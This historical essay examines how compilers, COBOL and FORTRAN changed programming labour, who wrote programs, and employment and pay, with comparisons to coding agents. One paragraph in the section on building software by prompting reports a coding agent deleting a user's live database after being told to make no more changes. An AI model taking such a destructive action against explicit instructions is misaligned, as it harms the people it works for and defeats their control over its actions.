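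In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, estimated that a suitable high-level language might raise productivity "as much as five times". He started from Corbató's figure of 1,200 debugged PL/I statements per person-year on the Multics operating system. That figure was in line with other system software projects, but those projects counted machine words, and Brooks reckoned that each Multics statement did the work of three to five words of hand-written code. He also cited a report of a constant 2,400 statements a year in assembly language, FORTRAN and COBOL. The fivefold figure is the top of a range from a single operating system, which Brooks was comparing with other teams' projects. In the chapter *Calling the Shot*, he acknowledged that hardly anyone had published data on writing system software in high-level languages.

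Other evidence shows more clearly that compilers saved work than how much they saved. In *The Multics PL/1 Compiler*, Freiburghouse describes how four experienced programmers built a later compiler for Multics in 18 months, and estimates that it would have taken twice as long in assembly language with punched cards and batch runs. That estimate combines the benefit of the language with the benefit of working at a terminal. In *The Role of Programming Language in Estimating Software Development Costs*, Harrison and Adrangi (1986) analysed 279 US Defense Department projects and found that COBOL, FORTRAN and PL/I all took less effort than assembly language for projects of the same size. They also wrote, almost thirty years after FORTRAN's release, that there had been relatively little work on quantifying the effect.

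None of these measures counts improvements to a finished program. One Multics programmer rewrote the code that managed a storage drum in less than a month and cut it from 50,000 words to 10,000. Measured in instructions per month, that programmer's output was negative. Two others halved the size of a control program in under two months and made critical parts of it run five to ten times faster. Corbató considered this freedom to redesign invaluable, though he thought almost any compiler might have provided it. But the compiler itself took a lot of work to build. Its developers expected to spend six months on it and needed more than 15 to produce one that was barely usable.

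High-level languages probably cut the labour of designing, coding and testing a program by a factor of about three, and perhaps five in favourable cases. The 21-to-1 ratio is real, but it compares numbers of lines rather than amounts of labour. The tenfold claims apply either to coding without problem analysis or to calendar time on selected jobs.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

In his 1986 paper *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks later offered an explanation of why better languages could save only so much work. *Let's talk about LLMs*, a 2026 essay by a professional programmer, quotes much of his argument. Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essence, which is inherent in the software itself, and accidents, which come from the way people currently produce it. The essence is a structure of interlocking concepts, such as data, the relationships among them, and algorithms, and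 it stays the same whatever notation a programmer uses. Brooks believed that specifying, designing and testing this structure was the hard part of building software.

In the quadratic example, choosing the formula and deciding what to do when A is zero are part of the essence, while reserving a word of memory for B/2 is an accident of the machine.

Brooks then calculated, as in the computing centre example, that eliminating all accidental work could not make programmers ten times as productive unless it took up more than nine-tenths of their effort. He thought it no longer took up that much, and predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. High-level languages had brought their biggest gain when they first freed programmers from the details of the machine, and less accidental work remained.

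This fits the FORTRAN figures, but they cannot confirm it, because nobody in the 1950s measured how much of the work was accidental. It would be circular to infer that share from what compilers saved and then use it to explain the saving. The categories are also hard to apply before a tool exists. Expert programmers in 1954 regarded allocating index registers as a central skill of their craft, and it came to look accidental only once the compiler could do it.

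The computer scientist David Harel made a similar objection in the 1992 article *Biting the Silver Bullet*. He asked readers to imagine that someone had published Brooks's argument in 1952, just before decades of enormous progress. He also objected to judging each proposed remedy in isolation and over only ten years, since several modest improvements can multiply into a large one. Brooks replied in 1995 that the argument could not be moved back to 1952, because accidental difficulties plainly dominated programming then. This is a reasonable defence of the 1986 prediction, but it makes the argument depend on an estimate of how much accidental work remains, which is easy to get wrong.

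Brad Cox, who created the programming language Objective-C, argued in 1990 that a market in reusable software components could bring the large gains that Brooks ruled out. A programmer who buys a component doesn't have to design it, and so avoids essential work as well as accidental work. Brooks had made a similar point in 1986 when he recommended that organisations buy software where they could instead of building it. The 704's users already reused software on a small scale whenever they called a square-root routine from the library.

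*Let's talk about LLMs* argues that Brooks's limit also applies to language models. Brooks's rule of thumb for scheduling allowed only a sixth of a project's time for coding, so making coding instantaneous would speed up the project by a factor of just 1.2. The paper also suggests that in mature fields, removing all the remaining accidental difficulty would probably not even double productivity.

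That conclusion follows if the model only writes code. A compiler could not go further because it needed a complete source program before it could start. A coding agent can propose a design, write tests and revise both after seeing the results, all of which Brooks counted as essential work. The limit for agents therefore depends on how much specification, design and testing people still have to do or check.

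## Did English-like languages let non-programmers program?

A compiler could also save programmers' labour by letting other people write their own programs. Grace Hopper's group at Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computers, tried to do this for business. Engineers already shared a notation, and Hopper pointed out that SIN meant the same thing in Berlin and Tokyo, but business had no such notation. The group therefore wrote out what people were doing in more than 500 data-processing programs and found that about 30 verbs covered the work. In December 1953 it proposed writing business programs in English statements.

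In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Captain Grace Hopper* (1980), Hopper divided people into those who like symbols and those who hate them, and said each group needed its own kind of language. She had tried teaching symbols to executives, who told her to throw them out. History of Information's *Grace Hopper Writes "Flow-Matic" for the UNIVAC II* quotes her inviting her critics to try teaching symbols to a vice-president, a colonel or an admiral.

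Her group's language, FLOW-MATIC, reached customers in early 1958. Sperry Rand's manual, *FLOW-MATIC Programming System* (1958), promised that accountants and operating managers could use the language "with little training". The company's brochure for another computer, Remington Rand's *UNIVAC Solid State 90 General Description* (1959), promised that English programs would give managers more control by improving communication with "their computer personnel". Unlike the first promise, which was about writing programs, the second was only about reading them, and it presupposed that customers would still employ programmers.

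The manual gives reasons to doubt the first promise. Its introduction says that every installation needs experienced career programmers to find flaws and solve the hard problems. Writing the English sentences was the last of six steps, after designing the data system, defining the run and drawing three charts. The chapter on charts and writing programs is nine pages long, and the next chapter, on laying out the data on pre-printed forms, is 25.

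### A payroll calculation in COBOL

COBOL, the Common Business Oriented Language, adopted FLOW-MATIC's English verbs and its separation of data descriptions from instructions. These abridged lines, in the style of early COBOL, work out weekly pay from a file of time cards:

```
DATA DIVISION.
01  TIME-CARD.
    02  EMPLOYEE-NO    PICTURE 9(6).
    02  HOURS          PICTURE 99V9.
    02  HOURLY-RATE    PICTURE 9V99.
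01  PAY-LINE.
    02  GROSS-PAY      PICTURE 99V99.

PROCEDURE DIVISION.
NEXT-CARD.
    READ TIME-CARDS AT END GO TO FINISH.
    MULTIPLY HOURS BY HOURLY-RATE GIVING GROSS-PAY ROUNDED
        ON SIZE ERROR GO TO CHECK-CARD.
```

In the data division, each 9 stands for a digit, and V marks the place of a decimal point that isn't punched on the card. The digits 375 under HOURS therefore mean 37.5 hours. If a clerk punches them one column too far to the left, the program will multiply the wrong numbers.

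Someone who works 37.5 hours at $2.45 earns $91.875. The program pays $91.88 if the programmer includes the word ROUNDED and $91.87 otherwise. Someone who works 48 hours earns $117.60, which does not fit into the four digits of GROSS-PAY. The SIZE ERROR clause sends that card to a separate procedure. If the programmer had left the clause out, the employee might have received $17.60. The programmer also has to decide what happens at CHECK-CARD, and whether hours beyond 40 earn a higher rate.

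A manager could probably follow the multiplication, and might notice that there is no rule for overtime. The same manager would be much less likely to notice that GROSS-PAY is one digit too short. Even the punctuation matters. Consider these two sentences:

```
IF HOURS IS GREATER THAN 40 PERFORM OVERTIME.
ADD 1 TO CARD-COUNT.
```

Without the first full stop, the program counts only the cards with overtime. Shneiderman observed in *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* (1985) that programmers often missed this full stop when reading programs, and sometimes when writing them.

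### From the Pentagon to general use

Planning for COBOL began on 28 and 29 May 1959, when computer users, manufacturers, universities and government representatives met at the Pentagon. They wanted one business language that would run on every make of computer. The Defense Department published the first specification in April 1960. That December, according to History of Information's *Grace Hopper and Colleagues Introduce COBOL*, essentially the same COBOL program ran on two makes of computer.

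The committee that designed COBOL in the second half of 1959 thought of it as a stopgap. Jean Sammet, a member, recalled that a second committee was supposed to have the time to develop a really good language. In a passage quoted in slides on Speaker Deck, she was certain that her committee would have worked quite differently had it known how long people would use COBOL. Much of the design came from FLOW-MATIC. Hopper, who was not a neutral judge, put the share at 95 per cent and said she had credited IBM's rival language, Commercial Translator, mainly to keep IBM on board.

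COBOL spread partly because the US government was such a large customer. Daphne Kilner, reporting on a British conference in 1962, wrote that the Defense Department owned by far the most computers in the United States and tried to insist that every machine it bought could run COBOL. HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, includes an extract from her report in its entry *COBOL*. British manufacturers had no such customer, and when a committee of the British Computer Society advised against the language as it then stood, all but one carried on mainly with their own languages.

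American manufacturers also needed to know how much of COBOL they had to provide. *COBOL General Information* (1961), an IBM manual, describes a minimum that every compiler had to include and an optional remainder. By 1965, a survey in the same encyclopaedia reported that COBOL ran, in various forms, on every commercial computer. The government made COBOL a federal standard with *Announcing the Standard for Common Business Oriented Language (COBOL)* (1970), a Federal Information Processing Standards publication.

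### Who wrote COBOL, and who read it?

The people who wrote programs in English-like languages were mostly programmers. The best early evidence comes from the US Air Force's Air Materiel Command, which used AIMACO, a close relative of FLOW-MATIC. John Jones, who described the project in 1960, reported that "a large number of programmers" had used it successfully, but did not mention managers writing programs. Shneiderman counted the creation of a large community of data-processing programmers among COBOL's achievements. Many of them may have been people who would never have learned assembly language, so COBOL could have opened the occupation to more people without making it unnecessary.

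The committee wanted both novice programmers and managers to benefit. But in her history of COBOL, excerpted in XPUB's *Materials*, Sammet admitted that the committee gave little thought to making the language easy to learn. It concentrated on making programs easy to read, and it never set criteria or tests for readability either.

The testimony on whether managers read COBOL is therefore all opinion. John Jones thought AIMACO had made at least some progress in showing that English could help managers and programmers communicate. COBOL's promoters had said that vice-presidents could read it after an afternoon's instruction. In a 1963 interview, Fletcher Jones, president of Computer Sciences Corporation, called this "a laughable assertion now, as it was then". Both men had an interest in the answer. John Jones was describing his own organisation's project, and Fletcher Jones's company had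 helped develop FACT, a competing language, though the company had also written a COBOL compiler.

Shneiderman argues that English helped so little because a program's meaning is at least as hard to grasp as its syntax. This fits the payroll example, where every word is familiar but it is hard to work out what happens to a 48-hour card. It also fits the labour market, where, according to O'Reilly's *On COBOL*, state governments and banks call for COBOL programmers about every five years. These shortages would not occur if office managers could maintain the programs themselves, although knowledge of a particular old system may be scarcer than knowledge of the language.

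### Engineers and spreadsheet users

FORTRAN had more success with non-programmers, although its makers promised less. General Motors Research had 15 to 20 full-time programmers in the mid-1950s, and they were a bottleneck. Ryckman explained that the laboratory planned to relieve it by training other groups to program, and these groups soon did much of the FORTRAN work. He thought the language was closer to the way an engineer thinks. Newcomers still had trouble because the compiler reported a missing parenthesis as a "nonzero level reduction".

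In a 1959 talk that HOPL also reproduces, Charles Katz described a growing number of "nonprogrammer" users, experts in their own fields who wanted results quickly and cheaply. He warned that nobody could yet simply state a problem and expect the computer to choose a method.

Spreadsheets are strong evidence against the idea that engineers succeeded because they were comfortable with symbols, as Hopper's two kinds of people would suggest. After VisiCalc appeared in 1979, accountants and managers took readily to formulas such as B2*C2, which are more like FORTRAN than COBOL. They had apparently been willing to learn symbols when doing so got them something they wanted.

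Engineers using FORTRAN and accountants using spreadsheets had advantages over managers using COBOL. They were usually solving their own problems and knew roughly what the answers should be. Engineers already knew the notation. Spreadsheet users had little notation to learn, could see the data in rows and columns instead of describing its layout in advance, and saw a new result after every change. Many of these programs were also small and had one user.

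A company payroll has to run every week for years on files that other programs share, and a mistake affects everyone on the staff. Even a manager who could read COBOL perfectly had good reason to leave that job to a specialist. Managers were better suited to occasional questions, such as a sales analysis, and Sperry Rand had advertised FLOW-MATIC for these too. But a FLOW-MATIC compilation could take almost two hours, so a manager could not experiment as a spreadsheet user can. Nobody compared these explanations at the time, and I would not put much weight on any one of them alone.

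### Dijkstra's objection

COBOL used English words, but it was never a natural language. Hopper's group had shown this with a demonstration program for pricing an inventory. They replaced its English words with French ones, then German ones, and the program ran as before. Hopper concluded that FLOW-MATIC was a code. Each word had one fixed meaning, and a sentence outside the permitted forms would not compile.

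In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against going further and instructing machines in ordinary language. He argued that people and machines have to communicate, and that a badly chosen means of communication can add work on both sides. The hope that people will have less to do if the machine does more overlooks this, because it assumes that the two are dividing a fixed amount of work.

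Dijkstra also argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that progress came with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. The few simple rules of formal notation exclude all sorts of nonsense that is easy to write in ordinary language without anybody noticing. He guessed that if computers had accepted only ordinary language from the start, computer scientists would have spent their time working back towards a formal system.

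The request "pay everyone for the hours on their time cards" doesn't specify how to round, what overtime rate to use or what to do with a suspicious card. A COBOL programmer has to settle these points while writing the program, even if only by accident through the choice of PICTURE clause. A language model settles them too, but the person who made the request may never learn that there was a choice. That person then has to make these decisions while checking the program rather than while writing it.

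Dijkstra's argument is weaker where there is an obvious default. Most employers round to the nearest cent, so a model that does the same saves its user a decision. A coding agent can also ask about overtime before it starts, and the user can check a trial payslip and have any mistakes fixed. Dijkstra did not consider this kind of exchange because he was thinking of machines that obey instructions literally. He also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to make as to use. They took decades to make, but many people now use them.

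### Building software by prompting

Some evidence from 2025 supports Dijkstra on the need for precision. Francesca Lucchetti and colleagues studied prompts in which students who had taken one programming course asked a model to write short functions. Success depended more on whether a prompt contained the necessary information than on whether it used the right technical terms. Students who failed often got stuck making trivial changes to the wording. These students had some training, and they used an early model. Current models would fill more of the gaps correctly, but somebody would still have to supply details such as a company's overtime rule.

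People without training can finish working applications, but the failures tend to be in parts they cannot see. In 2025, employees of Replit, which sells a coding agent, examined 1,645 web applications built with Lovable, a competing tool that creates applications from prompts. In 170 of them, about 10%, outsiders could access users' data. Replit had a commercial interest in the result, but this type of error is plausible because an application that shows customers their own orders looks the same on the screen whether or not it also lets them fetch other customers' orders.

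Replit's own agent failed in a different way that July. It deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, after he had told it to make no more changes. The instruction was clear, so ambiguity does not explain the deletion. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically, a precaution a professional would normally have taken at the start. Agents have improved a great deal since, and neither case gives a failure rate for current ones.

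Trained programmers also have to spell out what they want. In *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a computer science teacher describes using a coding agent every day. The command he values most makes him state his assumptions before the agent builds anything. For someone without training, an agent that asks about assumptions could be more useful than one that writes better code. But it can only help if the user knows the answers, and many users have never considered questions such as who may read which records.

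### Translating old COBOL

Businesses and governments kept their COBOL programs for decades because replacing a working program is expensive and risky. Even a new version of COBOL could require them to convert old programs. In 1978 Hopper jokingly threatened to shoot members of language committees who changed COBOL without supplying a way to do this automatically. The National Bureau of Standards (1983) estimated that a proposed revision would bring the federal government $90.2 million in benefits and cost it $17.9 million, mostly for converting old code.

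Language models may lower the cost of moving such systems to other languages. In February 2026 Anthropic promoted its coding agent, Claude Code, for analysing and modernising COBOL. Shares in IBM, whose mainframes run much of the COBOL in use, fell by about 13 per cent that day. The fall reflects investors' expectations and is weak evidence of how well the translations work.

Dijkstra's objection applies less to translating an existing program than to writing one from a prompt. The existing program already specifies every detail of rounding and record layout, and engineers can run both versions on the same data and compare the results. If a translated payroll program leaves out the rounding, they will see the difference after running a few ordinary time cards.

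Rare cases are harder. Suppose the translated program has a wider field for GROSS-PAY. It will pay $117.60 to the employee with the 48-hour card, whereas the old program sent that card to CHECK-CARD. A test with ordinary weeks would miss this change, and a test that included the card would show only that the two programs differ. The narrow field may have been an oversight in the 1960s, but the payroll office may since have come to rely on it to catch unapproved overtime, so somebody has to ask the office before deciding which program is right.

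## What did compilers do to programmers' jobs?

Compilers cut the labour that went into a typical program, and FORTRAN let engineers write programs that would otherwise have needed a professional programmer. Either change could have left fewer jobs for programmers, and the economist Herbert Simon expected the occupation to become extinct. Instead, employment in computing grew for the rest of the century. How much compilers contributed to that growth is hard to say, because computers also became far cheaper over the same years.

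### Shortage and growth

Employers were short of programmers before compilers came into general use. Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process* describes a 1954 conference on training computer staff, held at Wayne University in Detroit. There were already between 2,000 and 4,000 jobs in computing. Employers generally thought that programmers needed mathematical training, but in 1951 the United States had only about 2,000 mathematicians with doctorates.

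The System Development Corporation, which was responsible for the programs of the US Air Force's SAGE air-defence system, was the largest employer of programmers and trained its own. A 1954 estimate found that all the computer manufacturers together could provide 2,500 student-weeks of instruction a year. In 1957 the corporation gave its own staff more than 10,000. Between 1956 and 1961 it trained 7,000 programmers and systems analysts (analysts work out what a program should do before programmers write it). Many of them soon left for other employers. The training began a year before IBM released FORTRAN, so the early growth in the number of programmers owed more to the Air Force than to cheaper programming.

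A widely quoted 1967 study estimated that there were 100,000 American programmers and that employers immediately needed at least 50,000 more. *Fortune* magazine reported that competition had made programming probably the best-paid technological occupation in the country. Some New York firms sent programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them permanent jobs on release.

Taken literally, the 1967 figures mean that a third of programming jobs were vacant. In such a market, a labour-saving tool can reduce vacancies long before anyone loses a job. But the shortage was mainly of experienced people. In 1968 a research group on computer personnel complained of "growing hordes" of programmers with no recognised standard of training. *Enumerating full-time programmers*, a 1974 recount, counted 180,000 programmers in 1973, considerably fewer than earlier reports had suggested. It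 advised colleges to consider whether the job market justified so many programming courses.

Official counts of computer workers are hard to compare because they define and group the jobs differently. *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, counted 765,200 computer workers in 1970, more than four times as many as in 1960. Only 176,500 of them were programmers. The largest group was the 300,000 keypunch operators, who typed data onto cards. *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen, 2016) gives a lower total for 1970 because the Census Bureau defines computer work differently, but it uses a single definition, from 2010, for every census since 1970. Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006) goes back to 1950 but puts programmers in the same category as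 technicians.

| Year | Computer occupations (Beckhusen) | Share of labour force | Mathematicians and information technologists (Indicators) | Technicians and programmers (Indicators) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | – | – | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| 1960 | – | – | 18,000 | 181,000 |
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% | 157,000 | 397,000 |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% | 317,000 | 507,000 |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% | 784,000 | 800,000 |
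| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% | 1,881,000 | 700,000 |

The figures in the last column fell in the 1990s, while computing as a whole more than doubled. Changes in job titles probably explain part of this. The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?*, a page on a historian's website, explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics began tracking programmers only in 1972 and revised its categories in 1983 and 2000. It attributes much of the apparent decline after 2000 to moving people into new categories. By 2014 the census counted 1.1 million software developers and only about 440,000 programmers.

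Some of the growth was also in work that had little to do with writing programs, and these workers should not be counted as programmers whose jobs compilers created. The Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data*, which applies one classification to both years, shows that the number of people administering databases, running networks or analysing data communications rose from about 66,000 in 1990 to about 608,000 in 2000.

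There is little sign of mass displacement. In 1983, 3.1 per cent of computer programmers were unemployed, compared with 9.9 per cent of all American workers, according to Science and Engineering Indicators' *Unemployment rate, by occupation* (2006). The rate for programmers stayed below the general rate for the rest of the decade. These figures can miss programmers who left for other work, but an occupation in decline would not normally have such low unemployment year after year.

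### Was there a class of coders?

In one common account, this growth is compatible with automation because the early workforce had two kinds of workers. Programmers planned the calculation, and lower-paid coders turned the plan into machine instructions. On this account, the compiler eliminated the coders' jobs and left the programmers with the interesting work.

The division certainly existed on paper. Between 1947 and 1949 Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann published what became the main textbooks on programming, in which they split the work into six steps. A scientist would do the first five, from formulating the problem to working out how control would move through the program, and a coder would do only the last, writing out the instructions. They based this division on ENIAC, an early electronic computer whose coders were women, and on the teams that had previously done such calculations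 by hand.

In practice the ENIAC coders did much more. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) describes how they often had to go back to the mathematics to finish the coding, and how some scientists ended up leaving all six steps to them. They also learned the machinery well enough to tell a hardware fault from a programming mistake. A draft UNIVAC manual of 1949 still distinguished the programmer from the coder, but the published version dropped the distinction.

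There is little evidence that many employers in the 1950s had separate coders. When someone from an aircraft company asked how many programmers and coders it took to keep a UNIVAC busy, the reply was that UNIVAC installations had operators and programmers but did not treat coders as a separate group. At a 1954 summer conference at MIT, only 8 of more than 50 participants said their groups distinguished coders from programmers, and only Douglas Aircraft kept to the distinction strictly.

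The coder appears most often in the writings of Grace Hopper, who was promoting automatic coding. Three articles by Hopper and her team in 1955 contain about 60 per cent of all the mentions of human coders in two leading trade magazines between 1954 and 1960. Hopper admitted in 1954 that nobody had ever clearly separated the jobs of programmer and coder, but described the coder's function as the first that the computer would take over. This was an appealing way to present a compiler, because it implied that the machine would replace a clerk rather than the expert customer.

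The absence of a job title doesn't prove that nobody did the job. *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958) lists a "coding clerk" who converts programmers' instructions into machine code, but adds that many companies had no such clerks because their programmers did the coding. Hopper thought that the word "coder" had probably begun as a pay grade between trainee and programmer, and something like that grade survived. Business Automation's *EDP Jobs and Salaries* (1969), a survey of 2,367 installations, has no job description for a coder. Junior programmers code instructions as part of their work, and senior programmers may do so too.

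Compilers seem to have automated part of almost every programmer's job but very few entire jobs, which helps explain why the transition caused so little visible unemployment. A programmer who no longer had to allocate registers could spend the time on design or on the next program, but a clerk hired only to write machine code would have had to learn a different job.

The old division later reappeared in official statistics. In the classification that Beckhusen uses, software developers analyse needs and design software, while programmers work from specifications "drawn up by software developers or other individuals". Those programmers write in high-level languages, so compilers did not end the idea of separating design from coding.

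### Kraft's deskilling argument

Even if compilers didn't eliminate programmers' jobs, they might have made them worse. In his 1977 book *Programmers and Managers*, the labour historian Philip Kraft argued that managers were trying to simplify and standardise programming so that they would depend less on skilled people. He took the idea from Harry Braverman, who had argued that managers in general break skilled work into routine pieces to control it. Kraft thought the same was happening in software through new languages, the separation of planning from execution, and structured programming, a style that restricts programmers to a few standard forms of branch and loop. He concluded that most programmers now simply carried out work that someone else had assigned.

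Kraft had good evidence of what managers wanted. General Electric claimed that its G-WIZ compiler would let managers do their own programming. IBM advertised PL/I with a miniskirted character, Susie Meyers, who had no programming experience but could supposedly handle both business and scientific work. Critchlow and colleagues also observed that staff made up so much of customers' costs that manufacturers had a strong incentive to make computers that needed fewer staff.

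Ensmenger and Aspray object that Kraft took such claims at face value. An advertisement is evidence of what the seller thought would appeal to a manager, not of what happened after the manager bought the product. Ensmenger and Aspray concede that historians know little about programmers' own experience, because most surviving sources were written for employers.

The evidence on how compilers affected programmers' skills is mixed. Compilers made some hard-won knowledge less valuable, such as how to fit a loop into three index registers. But Willis Ware, a computing expert writing in 1965, estimated that at least half the hours in a programming project went on defining and analysing the problem, work that no improvement in languages would shorten. Ensmenger argues that FORTRAN and COBOL raised programmers' status by removing tedious work and leaving more time for design.

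Critchlow and colleagues interviewed computer manufacturers and users in the early 1970s. The manufacturers generally expected programming to become simpler, but two users expected the work to become more demanding. One said that new software left staff with less routine coding and more complex analysis. The other expected high-level languages to become so complex that fewer machine operators would be able to work their way up to programming. These users represent only two of the 136 sites in the survey.

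Managers do not seem to have gained much control either. In a 1971 study, the sociologist Enid Mumford singled out data processing as a field that had not accepted the philosophy of simplifying jobs. Managers who imposed an unpopular method also risked having to replace their programmers, because turnover was high. In the 1969 Business Automation survey, 23 per cent of installations with turnover figures lost more than 30 per cent of their programmers in a year.

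Kraft's argument is more convincing on professional status, which he thought employers encouraged to discourage unions. Only 206 installations in the same survey reported any union members, who were mostly keypunch and machine operators. Just over half paid no overtime to analysts and programmers, usually on the grounds that they were professionals. Programmers had few of a profession's usual protections, such as control over who could enter it, and many complained that the job led nowhere. They could move easily to another employer but seldom into management.

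Pay is probably the best test available, because an employer who can replace skilled workers with less skilled ones would normally pay less. Beckhusen gives median earnings, in 2014 dollars, for people who worked full-time, year-round. Her computing figures exclude managers.

| | 1970 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Men in computing | $74,180 | $80,895 |
| All men | $55,690 | $49,150 |
| Women in computing | $57,315 | $70,385 |
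| All women | $31,770 | $39,055 |

Men in computing earned 33 per cent more than men in general in 1970, and 65 per cent more in 2014. Women in computing earned about 80 per cent more than women in general in both years. Kraft acknowledged that a few experts would do well while everyone else became worse off, but these figures compare median earnings, which a few high salaries would barely affect.

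These figures have a serious weakness. They begin 13 years after FORTRAN's release, so they would not show whether compilers reduced pay in the early 1960s, although *Fortune*'s account of the 1967 market makes such a drop unlikely. The mix of jobs also changed after 1970. I think Kraft was right about what many managers hoped for, but that high demand for programmers prevented most of them from getting it.

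### Women in programming

Employers have often hired women at lower pay when a job became routine. Ensmenger and Aspray point out that if Kraft was right, women's share of programming work should therefore have risen.

Women were the first programmers of ENIAC, but the expansion of business computing in the 1950s brought in so many men that programming soon became mainly a male occupation. In a 1964 survey, 76 per cent of respondents expected the proportion of women to rise. Some employers favoured women for reasons other than skill. One article of the time said that women were more content to stay in a job without promotion, so employers got more from the training they paid for. Advertisements for automatic programming also used women to suggest cheap labour that would give managers less trouble.

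Women held 16 per cent of computing jobs in 1970 and 31 per cent in 1990, according to Beckhusen. By 2014 their share had fallen to 25 per cent, while their share of all jobs had risen from 38 per cent in 1970 to 47 per cent.

Kraft's theory would predict the rise before 1990, but women were also entering many other occupations, and those in computing continued to earn far more than women elsewhere. A steady loss of skill also does not easily explain a rise followed by a fall. Ensmenger and Aspray consider other explanations for the decline, including a competitive culture and a reputation for solitary work. None of the figures isolates an effect of compilers. COBOL and FORTRAN were already well established by 1970, and there is no comparable count for the 1950s.

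### When cheaper programming creates jobs

The growth in employment would be easier to interpret if we knew how strongly demand responded to price. Suppose that a compiler cuts the labour in each program to a quarter, as the Service Bureau Corporation's records suggested, and makes the complete job 2.3 times cheaper. If *e* is the elasticity of demand, and stays constant, customers will buy 2.3^e times as many programs. Employment therefore changes by this factor:

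```
programs bought x labour per program  =  2.3^e x 1/4
```

With an elasticity of 1, customers buy 2.3 times as many programs, but programmers lose about 43 per cent of their work. Employment grows only if the elasticity, e, is above about 1.7, the point at which 2.3^e exceeds 4.

The threshold for jobs is higher than the threshold of 1 for total spending, because customers also pay for machine time. At the computing centre with the $100 bill, a compiler cuts the $50 for programmers to $12.50 and the $25 for debugging time to $6.25, but productive runs still cost $25, for a total of $43.75. Programmers used to receive half of every dollar spent and now receive less than 29 cents, so total spending has to rise about 75 per cent above the original $100 to keep them all employed.

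The threshold is even higher if programming was a smaller share of the cost. If programming and debugging made up only half the original cost, the cost of the complete job falls by a factor of 1.6, and employment grows only if the elasticity exceeds about 3.

But the price of machine time fell. The next table shows how employment changes if that price drops to a tenth of its old level, with and without a compiler. A value of 1 means no change, and the calculations use unrounded prices.

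| What changes | New cost of $100 of work | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | $43.75 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1.31 |
| Cheaper machine only | $55.00 | 1.35 | 1.82 | 2.45 | 3.31 |
| Both | $15.63 | 0.63 | 1.60 | 4.05 | 10.24 |

Cheaper machines always create programming jobs in this model, because they increase the number of programs without reducing the labour in each. The compiler's effect depends on what machines cost. At an elasticity of 1.5, a compiler introduced while machines are expensive cuts employment by 14 per cent. Once machines are cheap, the same compiler raises employment from 2.45 to 4.05 times its original level, because programmers then account for $50 of a program's $55 price and saving their labour lowers that price much more.

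At an elasticity of 1, employment rises by 60 per cent when both changes happen together, but it would have risen by 82 per cent without the compiler. The historical growth in jobs is therefore consistent with compilers having either created a great many jobs or destroyed some.

### Falling hardware prices

Hardware prices fell sharply. Paschell and Willis estimated that American organisations had installed about 1,000 medium and large computer systems for data processing by early 1958. A large one cost over a million dollars to buy, or at least $25,000 a month to rent. By the early 1970s the country had more than 100,000 computers, and Critchlow and colleagues defined a minicomputer as one that cost less than $25,000 to buy. These were different kinds of machine, so their prices are not directly comparable. But many more organisations could now afford a computer, and every computer needed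 programs.

Goldblum (1980), in *The Trends in Data Processing Costs*, found that components had become steadily cheaper over the previous twenty years, while most users paid more every year for their data processing. Elastic demand for computing could explain this, but so could new uses, economic growth or higher salaries, none of which is a response to the price of a program.

To see how much these other causes must matter, suppose that programmers' jobs grew fourfold in the 1960s, as computer jobs in general did, and that compilers alone were responsible. The elasticity in the model would then have to be about 3.3, so that halving the price of a program would make customers buy almost ten times as many. That seems very high for an average over all kinds of software.

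The two causes also cannot be cleanly separated, since each reinforced the other. Compilers made computers more useful to organisations without expert programmers, which helped manufacturers sell machines. Cheaper machine time in turn made slow compilers and inefficient object programs easier to tolerate. The model leaves out wages, which rose during the shortage and would have offset part of the fall in price. It also assumes that professionals write all the programs, although many FORTRAN users were engineers.

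The closest thing to a test with hardware held constant comes from General Motors Research, which began using FORTRAN in 1957 on a 704 it already had. Ryckman estimated that growth in the laboratory's workload tripled. If that meant three times as many new programs, each taking a fifth to a tenth of the coding effort, the laboratory needed only 30 to 60 per cent as many coding hours as it would have needed to write the smaller number of programs in assembly language. Since costs fell by a factor of 2½, the corresponding elasticity of demand is about 1.2, well below what would have kept coding hours from falling.

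I would treat that as a hint at most. Ryckman measured computer load, and one large program can use as much machine time as many small ones. He also based his growth estimate partly on measurements of programmers' productivity, so it is not independent evidence of demand. The estimate covers only the first months of FORTRAN, before customers had time to think of new uses. Ryckman also did not say whether the laboratory ended up with more or fewer full-time programmers.

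## How did compiled code come to be trusted unread?

Compilers saved labour only because programmers did not have to read all the output. Checking the 1,000 or so instructions of the 1957 FORTRAN job by eye would have taken much of the time that FORTRAN saved. Compilers are therefore an obvious precedent for expecting people to stop reading the code that language models write. But programmers stopped reading object programs because other ways of catching errors took over, not merely because they got used to compilers. In a few fields, engineers still have to examine the object code.

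### The first summer

John Backus's group released the FORTRAN compiler in April 1957, when they thought it had few enough errors to send out. Customers soon found more. Backus recalled a stream of telegrams, letters and phone calls, which Hal Stern passed to whoever had written the faulty section. That person found the error and made correction cards, which Stern sent to every installation. The corrections continued until late summer. The section that allocated index registers caused extra trouble because its author, Sheldon Best, had returned to MIT before it fully worked. According to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, David Sayre and Richard Goldberg had to study and diagram it before they could finish debugging it.

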